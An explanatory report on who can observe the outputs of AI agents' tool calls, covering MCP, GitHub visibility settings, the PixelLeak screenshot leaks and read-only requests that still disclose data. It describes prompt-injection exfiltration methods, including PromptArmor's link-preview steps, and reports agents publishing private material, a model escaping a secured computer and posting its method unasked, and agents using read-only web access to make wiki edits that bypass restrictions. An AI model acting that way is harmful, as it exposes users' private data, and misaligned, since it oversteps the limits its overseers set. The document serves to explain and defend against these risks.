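# Who can see the outputs of AI agents' tool calls

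## How a tool call works and who can see it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and operates other software, for example to search the web, read a company's files, open a bug report or send an email. A language model alone only produces text, so each of these actions needs a *tool*, an operation that ordinary code carries out when the model outputs a request for it. That request is a *tool call*. A tool call sends content outside the conversation between the user and the agent, where people the user never had in mind may be able to see it. They might be staff at the company that runs the tool, colleagues on a shared project, or anyone with a web browser. Who can see the content depends on where the call goes and what it leaves behind.

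### The path of a single call

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, describe a tool call as structured output in which the model selects a tool and supplies values for its arguments. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The example call in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification comes down to a name and one argument:

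```json
{ "name": "get_weather", "arguments": { "location": "New York" } }
```

Suppose a user types a question about the weather into a *host*, the application that runs the model and carries out its calls, such as a chat app or a coding agent. The host sends the model the question and a list of the available tools. If the model runs on another company's machines, as it often does, that company receives everything the host sends. The model then outputs the call above. It has no direct connection to a weather service, so the host passes the call to a *tool server*, the program that offers the tool and executes it. The tool server may be a small process on the user's laptop or a remote service that another firm operates. It probably queries a forecasting service, then returns a *tool result* of "72°F, partly cloudy". The host adds that text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write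 its answer.

Some calls take more than one request. A server can reply that it needs more input (a GitHub username, in the specification's example), and the host then sends the call again with the user's answer included.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to limit what each server's operator learns. Under the principles in its *Architecture* document (2026), the host keeps the full conversation history, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But the operator does receive whatever the model writes into the arguments, which can be much more than the tool needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The weather tool needs only a city and a date, but the agent sends the cancer centre's full name and street address. This reveals that the user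 probably has cancer to the weather service's operator, a separate entity with its own data policies.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, measured how much a run of such calls reveals about a user. They generated calls for 1,000 synthetic users and had four language models guess 17 attributes of each user from the calls and their results, without the conversation. The models got 26.25% of the attributes right, against 17.97% when they guessed without any calls. The first figure assumes an observer who can see every call in a task, such as the operator of a gateway that handles all of them. The share rose to 32.77% when four tasks from different areas of a user's life were linked. A single server gives a narrower view, and even the wider views yielded almost no specific identifiers, with 35 correct guesses in 16,000 attempts. Keeping servers separate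 therefore seems to give users some privacy, but none from an observer who can see all the calls.

### What "audience" means

The *audience* of a tool call is everyone who can observe content because the call took place, whether or not they look. One way to identify the audience is to ask who would be able to see less if the call had never happened. The audience normally includes the user and the host. Any other member is a *third party*, including companies, since their staff can read what their servers store.

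A tool call's output is usually visible to more people than the recipient the user names. If a user asks an agent to email a draft to Ana, the operator of the email tool can also read it, and so can an assistant who shares Ana's inbox.

A list of permitted actions doesn't determine who can see what an agent sends. Dong and colleagues point out that ordinary tool permissions control whether an agent may invoke a tool, but not what information it may include in the arguments or where that information may go. For example, the same permission to post in a channel applies whether the channel has four members or four thousand.

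Access control theory also distinguishes between being able to look and actually looking. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) models this distinction with two tables. A designer or administrator fills in the first, M, with the accesses that the policy permits. The system maintains the second, B, which lists only the permitted accesses that actually occur. The audience of a tool call is defined by M, because a tool designer can often find out before a call goes out who will be able to open a page, but nobody can know who will open it. Content also cannot be taken back once it has been sent. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows this formally for calls that an agent issues on a guess and then abandons. Once an outside observer keeps its own record of such a call, nothing the agent does afterwards can remove the call from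 that record.

Under this definition, a public bug report has an audience of everyone on the internet even if no one ever opens it, so the size of an audience is a poor guide to the harm done.

An MCP server can mark a piece of content in a result with an "audience" of user, assistant or both. This label indicates whom the content is for, but doesn't affect who else can access it.

### Request, side effect and result

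Content can become visible at three moments in a call. The first is the *request*, when the arguments leave the host. Under Mohammadi and colleagues' model, the tool's provider can typically see the arguments, the time and the account they came from. Someone watching the network can see the message's destination, timing and size, but encryption hides the arguments. An auditor can read whatever is in the host's log, which may be everything. Other customers on the same infrastructure can sometimes infer a little, such as which items are already in a shared cache.

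The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a tool server choose arguments to be copied into the headers of the web request, where load balancers and proxies can read them without opening the body. The specification warns developers against doing this with passwords, keys or personal data.

The user may be the only party who never sees a tool call's arguments, because many interfaces show only the agent's reply or a short summary of its actions. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent fetched a web address containing a synthetic secret. The agent's final reply did not mention the request, so the user could find the disclosure only in the record of the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends but does not require that hosts show users the inputs before a call goes out, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

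A *side effect* is anything the call creates or changes outside the conversation, such as a file, a comment, a calendar entry or a log line. Who can see it depends on where it is stored, and more people can gain access long after the call has finished, for instance when a new member joins the project.

The *result* travels the other way, into the host and the model's working text, and often onto the user's screen and into storage. An agent that has read a file in one call may also copy parts of it into the arguments of the next, so text that only one person could see becomes visible to others who never open the file.

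### A bug report with a log file attached

Suppose a developer's export job keeps crashing, and she tells her coding agent to file a bug report and attach the log. The log, which nobody has read closely, contains a customer's email address and the password to a test database. The project is a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The agent files reports with a tool called `file_bug`, which a separate company runs. The tool and the company are imaginary, but the rules about who can see what are GitHub's.

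The agent reads the log to describe the crash, so the host and the company that runs the model already have the password before the agent calls `file_bug`. The request then sends the title, description and log to the operator of `file_bug`, which passes them to GitHub. According to GitHub's *Attaching files* guide, a file attached in the browser uploads immediately, while the report is still a draft. If `file_bug` works the same way, the log will be on GitHub's servers even if the agent notices the password after attaching it and never submits the report.

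Once the report exists, anyone can open the log without logging in. If the repository were private, only people with access to it could open the log. Before May 2023, however, anyone with the direct address could open images and videos attached in private repositories. The access restriction GitHub announced in *More secure private attachments* (2023) did not cover files already uploaded.

People who watch a repository can also choose to be emailed about every new issue (GitHub's word for an entry in the bug tracker), and can have those emails sent to a personal address, according to GitHub's *Configuring notifications* guide. The email reproduces the content of the issue, so any log lines the agent pasted into the description are sent in full and can stay in a subscriber's mailbox indefinitely. Organisations on GitHub's enterprise cloud plan can restrict notifications to approved email domains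 to stop information "leaking into personal email accounts", according to GitHub's *Restricting email notifications for your organization*.

Editing the report afterwards doesn't fully remove the original text. GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment* explains that anyone with read access can view a comment's edit history, so the old text remains available until somebody deletes it from the history too. The emails can't be edited or deleted.

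For the public repository, the audience looks roughly like this:

| Who | Request | Side effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and model company | Title, description, any log text the agent read | The public report | Link to the report and any other returned text |
| Operator of `file_bug` | Title, description, full log | The public report and log | Everything the tool returns |
| Network observers | Destination, timing, size; any arguments copied into readable headers | Nothing beyond public access | Timing and size |
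| GitHub | Everything the tool server forwards | Report, log and edit history | Its own reply to the tool server |
| Project members | Nothing | Report, log and edit history | Nothing, unless someone shares the conversation |
| Email subscribers | Nothing | A lasting copy of the description | Nothing |
| Search engines and the public | Nothing | Report and log, with no login | Nothing |

If the repository were private, the last row would be empty. The network observers and the operator of `file_bug` would see the finished report only if they had access to the repository, though the operator would still have the copy it received in the request.

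Access rules differ between sites in ways that are hard to guess. GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, lets users mark an issue as confidential inside a public project, but an agent that does so does not restrict access to the issue's attachments. According to GitLab's *User file uploads* documentation, anyone with the address of a file in a public project can open it, whatever issue it belongs to. The address contains a random 32-character string, so a stranger is unlikely to guess it, but anyone who receives a forwarded link can open the file. In the GitLab ticket *Non-image attachments uploaded to confidential issues in public projects are viewable*, the person reporting the behaviour for a customer was not sure whether it was intended or a bug, and remarked that the customer seemed to expect everything in a confidential issue to be confidential. A model with only the word "confidential" to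 go on would probably expect the same.

### Accidents and attacks

This kind of exposure can happen without an attacker, as it did in the bug-report example. Glow's *PixelLeak* investigation (September 2026) found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations openly published on GitHub, after developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots to their work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found in tests that some agents writing a public summary from internal notes left in customer details that they should have anonymised.

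*Exfiltration* is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it, usually arranged by an attacker. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes a form in which the data goes into a tool's inputs and the tool sends it to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls. The action looks legitimate, and the tool itself may have no flaw. Who can see the content depends on the destination, not on whether an attacker or a careless agent chose it, so a designer can work out much of an action's audience without first estimating how likely an attack is.

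The attacker's usual method is *prompt injection*, which means placing text where the model will read it and follow it as an instruction. This works because a model receives its instructions and its working material together and cannot reliably distinguish them. The text may arrive in a message typed to the model, or in a web page, email or tool result that the agent reads while working. In the developer's project, a stranger could open an issue that tells any agent reading it to post the contents of a private configuration file as a comment. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* report, from July 2026, describes a similar real case in which researchers tricked GitHub's own AI agent into leaking private repositories. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog cites the programmer Simon Willison's list of what such a theft requires: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate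 with the outside. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so a session can meet all three conditions even when no single tool does.

Some cases fall between accident and theft. Dong and colleagues asked models to prepare a product offer and gave them a memo stating that the tool call had to include details such as the customer's age and income. The memo did not change the task or add a malicious tool. The models put protected details into the call's arguments in 40 of the 90 sessions whose rules forbade it. The customers were synthetic and the researchers captured the calls locally, so no data reached an outside service. The experiment shows that a plausible note about required fields can be enough to change what an agent tries to send.

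## Files, repositories and links that agents make public by mistake

To show someone a file, an agent has to put it where that person can open it. Many accidental exposures happen at this step, when the agent picks a place where anyone else with a web browser can open the file too. The names of a website's settings are a poor guide to what is safe, because sites use words such as "private" and "secret" to mean quite different things.

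### Private, restricted, unlisted and public

Who is authorised to open a file or repository is a separate question from who can find it. People are authorised if the server will give it to them, and they can find it if they can learn its address.

| Degree | Who is authorised to open it | Who can find it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The owner alone | The owner | A draft in a personal account |
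| Restricted | People or groups on a list, once they log in | Usually the same people | A company's internal repository |
| Unlisted | Anyone who has the address | Anyone who receives the address or comes across it | A shared link that needs no login |
| Public | Anyone | Anyone, by searching or browsing | A public repository |

The table's labels don't always match the sites' own. For example, GitHub calls a repository "private" even when four hundred employees can open it, but it counts as "restricted" in the table.

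Requiring authorisation protects a file more dependably than giving it an obscure address, because the server checks authorisation each time someone asks for the file. Anyone who has the link to an unlisted file can open it, and more people may get the link whenever somebody forwards it, pastes it into a chat or leaves it in a log. A tool designer therefore can't list the file's audience in advance, and should plan for it to include strangers. Unlisted files are still safer than public ones in practice, since a file may never have a second reader if its owner never shares the link.

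### Links that look more private than they are

A *gist* is a small page on GitHub for sharing code or text, and a user can make one public or secret. Secret gists do not appear in the site's list of new gists, and only their author can find them by searching. But anyone with the address can open one, and GitHub's *Creating gists* guide says they "aren't private". The guide opens by recommending a secret gist to people who aren't ready to share their ideas with the world, so a person or a model that reads only that line could easily take "secret" to mean restricted.

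People can open secret gists without logging in. Outsiders have evidently mistaken this for a security flaw, or at least GitHub expects them to. The rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report vulnerabilities, exclude it because it is an intentional feature. GitHub (2025) more accurately called these gists "unlisted" in an announcement about passwords and keys in them. GitHub scans secret gists for such credentials, even if nobody has shared the gist's address, and notifies the company that issued them.

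A secret gist is unlisted. Its user can make it public later but can't make a public gist secret, so if an agent makes a gist public by mistake, the user may only be able to delete it. Deletion may come too late, because each gist is a repository that anyone who opens it can copy, including its earlier versions.

Some file addresses give access to anyone who has them. *Images in Issues and Comments*, a set of instructions for coding agents, mentions that GitHub's programming interface returns download addresses containing a token that expires. A token is a string that a server accepts in place of a login, so until it expires, anyone with the address can download the file, even without access to the repository. An agent could expose the file just by copying the address from a tool result into a message. Testing the link first wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would open for the agent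 whether or not strangers could open it too.

Exposure is harder to spot when a private pull request links to a public repository. A *pull request* is a proposal to change a project's code, with a page where colleagues review the change. If a pull request in a private repository displays a picture from a public one, strangers can open the picture through the public repository, even though only colleagues can see the pull request. This is because the picture has its own address, and the server that holds it controls access separately. Reviewers can't see the problem, since the page looks the same to them whether the picture is public or private.

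### PixelLeak

In its PixelLeak investigation, the security company Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots that agents had put in more than 900 public repositories. Developers had wanted proof that a visual change worked, and the agents used public repositories so that reviewers could see the images. In 93% of cases, an employee had created the repository under their own username. The affected organisations include a frontier AI lab, one of the world's largest technology companies and several AI security companies.

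At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent verified it, created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account, and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a financial services firm, the exposed images showed a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client, and two screen recordings walked through the console that the firm uses to move money.

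The most complete leak was at a software vendor, where agents working for several engineers began publishing their screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a *skill*, a reusable set of instructions, to apply to every development ticket. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Later agents that used the skill had no particular reason to consider where the images were going.

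About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. According to its documentation (vipulgupta2048, *gitshot*), which is written for both people and agents, gitshot creates a public repository under the user's name if the user is logged in to GitHub's command-line tool and has configured no other image host. It uploads each image there as a release file, a kind of attachment that projects normally use to distribute finished software. Without that login, it sends the image to catbox.moe, a file host that requires no account.

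The documentation includes a privacy notice against uploading credentials, internal dashboards or private data this way. It also offers a skill that gives agents instructions on "when and how to use" the program. The warning may not reach whoever decides to upload. A developer who asks for a screenshot may never open the documentation, and an agent may find the upload command without reading the notice. The notice also slightly understates the exposure, because it describes the images as accessible to anyone with the address, but people can also find them by browsing the public repository.

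In all of these cases, only the reviewers needed access to the images, but everyone got it. Some images were easier to find than others. Those from gitshot sat under a tag called `_gitshot`, where anyone who knew to look for the tag could download them. Glow's researchers found them from outside, so obscurity clearly wasn't much protection. The figures count images that strangers could open, and strangers may have opened far fewer. They can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how many agents received the same kind of request and handled it safely.

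### Why the agents used public repositories

The agents were working through a command line, using text commands rather than web pages. GitHub's normal way to add a screenshot to a pull request was to drag the file into a comment box in the browser, and its command-line tool, `gh`, could only write text. GitHub (2026) said a person had to stop, open the browser, drag the file in and copy the result back, which an agent without a browser couldn't do.

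Text in a pull request can, however, display an image stored elsewhere if it includes the image's address. So the agents needed an address that would load for the reviewers. GitHub fetches such images through a *proxy*, a server between the reader and the image's host. According to GitHub's *About anonymized image URLs*, the proxy hides details of the reader's browser. The agents reasoned that a proxy fetching images anonymously could not open an image in a private repository. It could open images in a public repository, and the agents already had credentials to create a public repository.

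Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. Glow asked the agent to change the header colour in a version of Minesweeper, which was stored in a private repository, and show the result. In its reasoning, the agent noted that reviewers had to see the images and that the repository should contain only the file `index.html`. It concluded that the "only way to satisfy both" was to host the images elsewhere, and created a public repository, `sweeper-demo/pr-assets`.

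That conclusion appears to be wrong, or at least too broad. *Images in Issues and Comments* recommends putting pictures on a separate branch of the private repository and linking to them with a particular type of URL. Logged-in readers with access can then see the pictures because their browsers send proof of the login. Another common type of URL gives an error for private repositories, which may be why the agent thought the limitation was general. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an extension for the command-line tool, also stores images inside the repository and displays them only to people with access to it.

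The agent could have used a separate branch if the requirement about `index.html` covered only the proposed change, but not if it covered the entire repository. In either case, it could have left the screenshots on the developer's computer and explained why it couldn't attach them. The more basic problem is that the agent weighed two requirements in its explanation, and neither was to keep the images from strangers. It knew that the repository was private but treated this as a technical obstacle to displaying the images, when it was also evidence about who was supposed to see them. This was a single demonstration, though Glow considers the reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations.

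Instructions for agents can also be wrong about who has access. *Images in Issues and Comments* tells agents that anyone can open images uploaded through the browser, even people without access to the repository. Since 2023, however, GitHub has restricted access to new uploads in private repositories. An agent relying on the old rule might assume that a restricted upload is public and see no reason to choose it over a public repository.

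Other private methods existed, but they were unofficial and had drawbacks. The program *gh-image* (drogers0, 2026) imitates the browser, so images attached to private repositories stay private, but it does this by reading the cookie that keeps the user logged in to GitHub. The cookie gives full access to the account, and the documentation advises users to guard it like a password. A company could reasonably refuse to let agents handle such a credential just to upload a screenshot. In August, *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments* (Sheldon, 2026) described an undocumented upload address that accepted an ordinary access token, but Sheldon could not tell whether GitHub had opened it deliberately.

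On 1 September 2026, eight days before Glow began to notify the affected organisations, GitHub added an `--attach` option to `gh` in version 2.99.0. It uploads an image directly to an issue, pull request or comment. The option doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies install on their own machines, and agents with an older version of `gh` don't have it. A saved skill that directs agents to a public repository would also keep doing so until someone edits it.

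### "The agent works in my account, so what it creates is private"

A developer might feel safe because the agent isn't sending anything to a stranger's account. Laid out in full, the argument is:

1. The agent acts with my login or access token.
2. Whatever the agent creates with my login belongs to my account.
3. Only I, and people I have chosen, can open what belongs to my account.
4. Therefore only I, and people I have chosen, can open what the agent creates.

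Premise 1 is usually true of coding agents on a developer's own computer. Premise 2 is true of a repository or a gist, but it can fail when a tool has a fallback. For example, when gitshot falls back to uploading an image to catbox.moe, the image isn't in anyone's account.

The argument fails at premise 3. The owner of something on a website can generally change or delete it, but other people may still be able to read it. Visibility is set separately for each item, so one GitHub account can hold both private and public repositories. Strangers could open the manufacturer's billing screenshots even though these belonged to the developer's account throughout.

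When a person uses an account directly, many services generally keep its contents private until that person publishes them. An agent with the owner's login can also make them public, and the service can't detect whether the owner wanted that. Default settings don't reliably prevent this because they differ from tool to tool. GitHub's web form creates a secret gist unless the user chooses otherwise, but a secret gist is only unlisted, so anyone with the link can open it. gitshot's repository is public from the start.

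"My account" is also ambiguous for an employee, who may use one personal username for both the company's repositories and their own projects. The company can set rules for repositories in its GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its code. Those rules don't automatically cover repositories under the employee's own name, which is where most of the PixelLeak images were. Knowing whose account an agent uses doesn't establish whether it can make something public, because that depends on the limits of the agent's token.

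### Why company checks and text scanners missed the images

A security team that audits its company's GitHub organisation sees only the repositories in that organisation. Most of the screenshots were outside it, under employees' usernames, and at the manufacturer the agent had run on the employee's laptop. An audit would have shown no change, because the private repository was still private and the pull request contained only a link. Former employees make the problem worse because they keep their personal accounts when they leave.

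Scanners search text for things like passwords and access keys, but as Glow points out, they don't read pixels. They miss a password in a screenshot unless other software first recognises the letters. Even then, a scanner that looks for the formats of known keys would miss a billing record or an unreleased feature, because neither has a fixed format. Release files are also easy to overlook, because a repository can hold hundreds of them while its ordinary list of files looks empty.

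Glow therefore advises companies to list everyone who contributes or used to contribute to their private repositories, and to check the releases and gists in their accounts first. This finds images that an audit of the organisation would miss, but it also means that employers inspect the public parts of staff members' personal accounts. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the researchers' advice that security teams should control how agents are configured, since most agents can be set not to work unattended. Supervision would have helped in the Minesweeper test only if the person watching had noticed the word "public" in a request to create a repository.

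### A public gist, users' images and unfinished apps

PixelLeak depended on a missing feature in one company's tool, but agents have published things in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an incident during internal use in which an earlier version of the model was preparing code-related material for an employee and posted it as a public-facing gist "against the user's intent". Anthropic classed this as a reckless leak of internal technical material. Anyone could open the gist, so authorisation failed. If it was public in GitHub's sense rather than secret, it also appeared in the site's listings, where people could find it without the address.

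The same document reports a clearer case of output that anyone could open but few people were likely to find. In a test, Anthropic had a simulated user tell an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several websites that were "hard-to-find, but technically public-facing". Anthropic is fairly confident that in incidents like these the model was trying to complete a task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. It had not seen such severe behaviour in the final version. Its automated tests had given little warning because they were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers.

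On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026) reports that the agents put links to 53 images on websites without the company's knowledge. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says the number of images is unclear, because OpenAI's 53 cases could refer to images or to users with several images each. OpenAI had not disclosed what the images showed or whether they depicted real people. The disclosure also covered dozens of incidents involving outside parties, according to Mills's *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (2026).

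OpenAI described the links as not publicly accessible. That could mean the images were restricted to certain people, or that they were unlisted, so anyone with a link could open them. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's efforts to have the hosting platforms remove the images, but the wording allows either. If the images were unlisted, authorisation failed and the users were relying on nobody finding the links. If they were restricted, the mistake was smaller, but the agents had still given the images to outside platforms whose staff might be able to see them.

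The affected users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, and the images had passed through a filter meant to disconnect them from their owners. Neither the agreement nor the filter limited who could open the images. The filter may make it harder to trace an image to an account, but a photograph of someone's face or a letter showing an address can still identify a person.

Apps that agents build can be open to the public for similar reasons. Suppose the manager of a clinic asks an agent for a program to plan staff shifts, and the agent puts a first version online so that she can try it. She thinks of the app as a draft, and only she has the link. But if the agent didn't set up a login, anyone who finds the address can read the staff's names and working hours. Strangers may soon find it, because the authorities that issue security certificates for websites record the certificates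 in public logs, which often include the site's name.

Adding a login page might not fix this. The page is usually separate from the database that holds the shifts, and the database may return data to anyone who queries it directly. In that case the app looks restricted to the manager because she has to type a password, but other people can still get the data without logging in. She would have to ask who is authorised to open the database as well as the app.

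## Why a read-only action can still reveal information

The agents in the previous section exposed content by creating something, such as a repository, a gist or an app. An agent that only looks things up can also expose content, because it has to send its request to someone. Designers often treat such calls as harmless, which conflates three properties of an action: whether it changes anything, whether anyone can undo the change, and whether anyone outside observes it.

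### Changing nothing, being reversible and being unobserved

A call is *read-only* if it leaves files, messages and records outside the conversation unchanged. It is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state, and *unobserved* if no third party receives anything because of it. None of these properties guarantees another. The examples below assume the host and the model both run on the user's laptop.

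| Action | Does it change anything? | Can someone undo it? | Which third parties observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file on the laptop | No | Nothing to undo | None |
| Rename a file on the laptop | Yes | Yes | None |
| Overwrite a file that has no backup | Yes | No | None |
| Search the web | No, apart from the search company's logs | No, the company already has the query | The search company |
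| Post in a team channel, then delete the post | Yes | Partly, since people may have read it | The channel's members and the chat company |

Software engineers have good methods for handling the first two properties, such as backups and undo buttons, but these can't take back what an outsider has already seen. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that limiting an agent to read-only tools does not protect privacy. A label such as MCP's `readOnlyHint` therefore doesn't indicate who will see the call.

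### What a fetch or a search gives away

To fetch a web page, a tool sends the page's address to the server that holds it. Suppose a user asks an agent about cancer clinics near her, and the tool sends this request:

```
GET /clinics?specialty=oncology&city=leeds
Host: clinics.example
```

The text after the question mark is the *query*, which the server uses to decide what to return. The server has to decrypt it to answer, so the site's operator can read the whole line. The only part of an address that isn't sent to the server is anything after a `#` sign, which browsers use to jump to a place on the page.

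The server's operator usually keeps a copy of the request too, because most servers add every request to an access log, according to *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines web requests. Proxies and browsers also often record or display addresses. *HTTP Semantics* advises against putting anything sensitive in an address, since addresses "are intended to be shared, not secured". A browser may also send a site the address of the page it came from, in a header named Referer (the misspelling is official). If an agent using a browser follows a link to an outside site from an internal page whose address contains the name of an unannounced product, the outside site could learn the name.

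A search discloses its query in the same way. A person typing into a search box sees every word before sending it, but an agent writes the query itself, drawing on whatever it has read. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) found that agents often fill loosely defined fields with private details that the tool doesn't need.

The tool's operator may not know who asked the question. If the agent runs in a data centre, the request arrives from the data centre's network address, so a query about oncology clinics in Leeds could have come from any of the agent's users. This protection disappears if the query contains a name or the tool logs in with the user's account.

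A tool can keep the query out of the address by sending it in the body of the request, which fewer systems record. Until recently this normally meant using POST, the type of request that also submits forms and publishes comments. A host that kept an agent read-only by allowing GET requests and blocking POST requests would therefore force sensitive searches into the address, where more people can see them. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new type of request that reads without changing anything but carries its query in the body. Where servers support it, a host can keep an agent read-only without putting its searches in the address. The site's operator can still read the query, but fewer other people can.

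### Link previews in chat apps

An attacker can use a fetch to steal data. The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent request an address on the attacker's site, with the private data in the query. The attacker then reads the data from the site's log. The site doesn't need to return anything useful.

In a chat app, this can work even if the agent has no tool for opening web pages. Apps such as Slack and Telegram show a *link preview*, a small box with the title and picture of a linked page, and they have to request the page to make one. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* described the attack in these steps:

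1. The agent reads a document or web page that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. Following them, it writes the user a reply with a link to the attacker's site, and adds private data to the end of the link.
3. The chat app receives the reply and requests the linked page to build the preview.
4. The attacker reads the data in the site's log.

Previews remove the need for the user to click the link, because the data has already been sent by the time the user sees the message. The chat company's software sends the request, so a firewall around the agent wouldn't stop it.

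PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, was exposed by default when they talked to it through Telegram. Adding `linkPreview: false` to the Telegram section of its configuration file stopped the link preview requests. Willison (2024) had earlier shared a similar remedy for Slack from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which is for an app posting to Slack to set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false. Slack uses "unfurling" to mean making a preview.

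These settings stop the automatic request but leave the link in the message, so a user who clicks it still sends the data. They also work only if each developer knows about the problem. PromptArmor would like chat companies to let developers turn off previews for individual chats or channels, which would be easier to accept than losing previews everywhere.

Previews can also help an attacker when an agent reads them. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put hostile instructions into the titles, descriptions and snippets that software automatically collects from a linked page. In their local test system, such a page could make an agent send out sensitive information in its web requests.

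### Calls that the agent makes on a guess

Waiting for tools is slow, so some agents guess which calls they will need. The host sends these calls while the model is still deciding what to do, then discards the results it doesn't use. Mohammadi and colleagues use the term *ghost tool calls* for calls whose results are discarded.

In one example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law and answers from what it finds. It also searches for available apartments, looks up eviction law and queries a service that lists personal loan rates. The agent mentions none of this in its answer, but the companies that received the calls could infer that the user is facing eviction and short of money. The user never said so, and it may not be true.

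To measure how much such calls reveal, Mohammadi and colleagues wrote 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic. Claude Opus 4.7 saw what the tools' providers would see and picked the topic from a list. It was right 44% of the time when it saw only the calls that the agent ended up using, and 97% when it also saw the discarded ones. Allowing only read-only tools to run on a guess left the figure at 97%, as did removing sensitive text from the record afterwards. Replacing sensitive wording with generic wording before the call went out reduced the figure to 53%, and answering the call from a local substitute reduced it to 42%.

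The 97% is probably near the worst case, because the researchers planned the agent's calls by hand. When a language model planned the same tasks, the figure was 49% without protection and 4% with generic wording. On a larger set of 150 tasks, the figure was only about 10%, though a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. The read-only rule did slightly worse than no rule on the larger set, because it allowed the searches and lookups that reveal most about a user.

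Guessing saved fairly little time, cutting the median wait by 5.4% with a single tool and by 12.3% when several calls ran at once. Generic wording kept most of the 12.3% reduction, and agents completed roughly four fifths of their tasks with or without it. But the prototype was poor at recognising sensitive arguments, so a product that relied on rewriting them would need a much better detector.

### A "safe" request is safe only by convention

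So far the reads have really been reads. Whether a web request is one depends on the site that receives it.

Every web request starts with a *method*, a word for what the sender wants. The sender uses GET to request a copy of something, POST to give the server data to process, and DELETE to request that the server remove something. Fielding classes GET as "safe", meaning that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. That definition describes what the sender wants, but the server's owner decides what the server does, and the sender can't inspect it.

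Some changes that follow a GET request are trivial or expected. The server adds a line to its log, and a click on an advertisement usually charges the advertiser. A more serious example, which Fielding mentions, is editing software that puts commands into addresses, such as `page?do=delete`. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such a command when it arrives by GET, and warns that there may otherwise be "unfortunate side effects" when automated programs follow every link on the site. A site could also let a GET request save a comment or change a page. Everyone who can read the page would then see text that the agent put in the address, even though the tool had made only "safe" requests.

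The convention exists so that search engines can crawl the web and browsers can load pages in advance without risking harm. Fielding adds that the sender can't be held accountable for changes it did not ask for. That seems fair for a crawler, which follows links regardless of what they do, but it is a much weaker excuse for an agent that has read the site's instructions and knows that a particular address will publish its text.

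### "It only reads, so it can run without approval"

Asking a user to approve every search would make an agent tedious to use, so it is tempting to let all read-only calls run by themselves. The reasoning is roughly:

1. This call changes nothing outside the conversation.
2. A call that changes nothing outside the conversation can't do any harm.
3. Only calls that can do harm need approval.
4. Therefore this call can run without approval.

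A designer can check premise 1 for a tool that reads files on the user's own computer. For a tool that can open any web page, whether premise 1 holds depends on how every site behaves. Agents may also be able to write through access that a company intended only for reading. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents left more than 15,000 edits on a public wiki in 2026. *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they made the edits through web access that was meant to be read-only.

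Premise 2 is false even when premise 1 is true. The clinic search changed nothing of the user's, but it revealed to the site's operator that somebody was looking for an oncologist. Someone learning something can harm privacy even if nothing changes. Premise 2 is tempting because many of the harms programmers worry about, such as lost files and duplicate payments, do require a change.

Premise 3 is reasonable, though it arguably overrates approval. People who see many warnings learn to click through them, so asking about every fetch could make users less careful about the few that matter. Approval also protects users only if they can tell what the call will send. A prompt that reads "Allow the agent to open clinics.example?" omits the part of the address that contains the private information.

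A designer can let a read run without approval if it sends nothing private to anyone who isn't already entitled to it. Opening a page whose address the user just typed normally passes this test, but a search the agent composed from the user's email may not. Reading a local file also passes if the model runs locally, but the agent could then include the file's contents in its next request. The host therefore has to apply the test to each outgoing call, even if every earlier call in the session was harmless.

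### OpenAI's link check

OpenAI has automated part of this test for web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published in January along with a technical paper, starts from the observation that an address which already exists publicly on the web, independently of any user's conversation, is unlikely to contain that user's private data. The check has three steps:

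1. A crawler scans public pages, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds in an index. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
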